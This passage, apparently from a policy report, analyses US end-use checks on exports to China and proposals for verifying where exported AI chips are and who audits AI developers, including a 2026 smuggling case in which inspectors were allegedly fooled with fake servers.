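Axelrod had issued the policy himself, so he had an interest in its success. In September 2024 he gave a different account of the timing, saying that Chinese authorities had been more helpful since the country's COVID lockdowns ended, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). The pandemic could explain much of the two-year gap, since China restricted travel and visits of all kinds.

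The dates are some evidence that the policy, rather than the end of China's COVID lockdowns, improved cooperation. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60 days began on October 7, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, and so ended on December 6. That day, Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said that the Chinese ministry had become "more forthcoming", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China* (2022). China announced its main relaxation of COVID rules a day later, although it had eased some of them in November. The end of the lockdowns may have made more checks possible in 2023, but it can't easily explain an improvement that had already begun.

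BIS also increased its checks worldwide, from about 1,150 in 2022 to more than 1,500 in 2023. That increase of roughly 30 percent is far too small to explain the change in China from no checks to more than 90.

Some of the early checks probably cleared a backlog. Between the start of the policy and January 2024, BIS completed more than 130 checks in China, according to an official cited in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The pace had apparently slowed after the first seven months. The inspector general's figures nearly quadrupled between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, but they are a poor measure of Chinese cooperation because they include Hong Kong and count checks that BIS approved, including some that never took place.

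The policy very likely helped, but the size of its effect is unclear because BIS announced sweeping controls on chip sales to China on the same day. Those controls may have made Beijing more eager to protect the trade that remained.

### What a price can and can't buy

BIS can complete more checks without reaching the companies that divert equipment. Suppose it asks to visit 30 companies, three of which have passed equipment to the military. If the ministry admits inspectors to the 27 honest companies and stalls on the other three, BIS completes 90 percent of its checks and finds no violations. The removal of 25 of 28 entities from the Unverified List is consistent with either widespread honesty or this kind of selection.

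The United States would still gain something, because the three companies could lose their American suppliers. That penalty can limit further harm even if BIS never learns what the companies did. But it can't recover AI chips that have already arrived, which keep working after their owner is put on a list.

The threat of being put on the Entity List also works only on a company that listing would hurt. A company already on the list has little reason to fear it, and one that can buy good Chinese chips has less reason to fear it than one that can't. The policy penalizes China only for blocking a visit, so a government that admitted inspectors but insisted on inexperienced ones would face no penalty. A treaty could penalize that too, for example by suspending chip deliveries to a state that had rejected most of the available specialists.

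Earlier experience suggests that cooperation can fade. China had frustrated American checks for years before the 2004 agreement. Six months after the agreement, Kenneth Juster, the Commerce official in charge, reported that teams were making visits without "any resistance" and had found no misuse, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). He also said that the United States could license exports more flexibly to countries that gave it access, so countries already had a reason not to refuse. The checks had still stopped by 2020. Estevez acknowledged in 2022 that BIS had seen such changes of attitude before, and that success depended on how long this one lasted.

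### Who could check AI chips?

Because end-use checks start from a record of who bought the goods, they are more like routine inspections of declared sites than challenge inspections. Smuggled AI chips have no accurate record, so the best place to catch a diversion may be the country the chips passed through on their way to China.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider three kinds of inspector for exported chips: BIS, the exporting company, and private auditors accredited by BIS. As of September 2026, BIS had no system for accrediting auditors. Avellar and Grunewald favor methods that rely on the private sector because BIS has too few people and outdated technology. They doubt that even the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would be enough.

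They rate on-site inspection as highly effective but expensive, and recommend saving it for risky exports. Checking serial numbers requires an accurate list of the chips that should be there. US rules don't require most buyers to keep one, but foreign data centers approved under one BIS program must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

A criminal case from 2026 shows how a dishonest host might fool an inspector. American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a site with fake servers that didn't work and put real-looking labels and serial-number stickers on them. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines run, look for altered labels and verify the identity of everyone who meets them.

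Two other methods would avoid sending an inspector into the building. In one, BIS would pick a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip that had been smuggled to another country would be hard to bring back in time. Officials could examine the chip there without the host government having to admit an inspector, though it could still stop the shipment. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

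The other method measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometers. Each chip would sign its reply with a secret key to prevent another machine from answering for it. Owners could still try to deceive the system with unusually fast connections or by taking over one of the servers. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing the technology.

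A bill called the Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some form of location verification for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Such a rule would remove the need to agree on an inspector, but China would have to trust equipment designed by an American company. Location verification would also show only where a chip is, so it would not detect a company in Shanghai letting a military laboratory use its chips without moving them.

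### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

During a visit to China in August 2023, senior US officials told their Chinese counterparts what they expected from end-use checks and rejected requests to loosen controls on advanced technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023). Both sides agreed to communicate more, including through a working group on export control enforcement. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called this a first step and expected the subject to remain their area of greatest disagreement.

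Those talks concerned American goods in Chinese companies, not limits on AI that would bind both countries. The Shenzhen agreement on military AI applies to both countries but has no announced means of verification. Even a revised end-use agreement would not let China verify what American AI companies were doing.

### Who picks an AI developer's auditor?

Outside checks on AI developers also raise the problem of who chooses the inspectors, but the inspected party is a company rather than a country. Illinois has a law on annual independent audits, and California has a registry of auditors. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, as are some developers' pledges to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company.

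An auditor can count as independent even when the company it audits chooses and pays it, as companies commonly do with the accounting firms that audit their finances. AI developers that hired their auditors this way would have the same power as the plants in Gujarat. A registry can exclude unqualified auditors, but a developer free to choose from it could still look for the most lenient one. To prevent that, a state could assign auditors from the registry and pay them from a central fund, as in the Gujarat trial.

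Voluntary arrangements leave the developer with more control. No law forces a company to accept a particular auditor under the accord, and a company that admits evaluators under its own pledge can later dismiss them unless a contract prevents it. This gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism, as it does treaty inspectors whom the host can strike off a list. A government could discourage such dismissals by refusing to buy AI services from any developer that dismisses evaluators without good cause.
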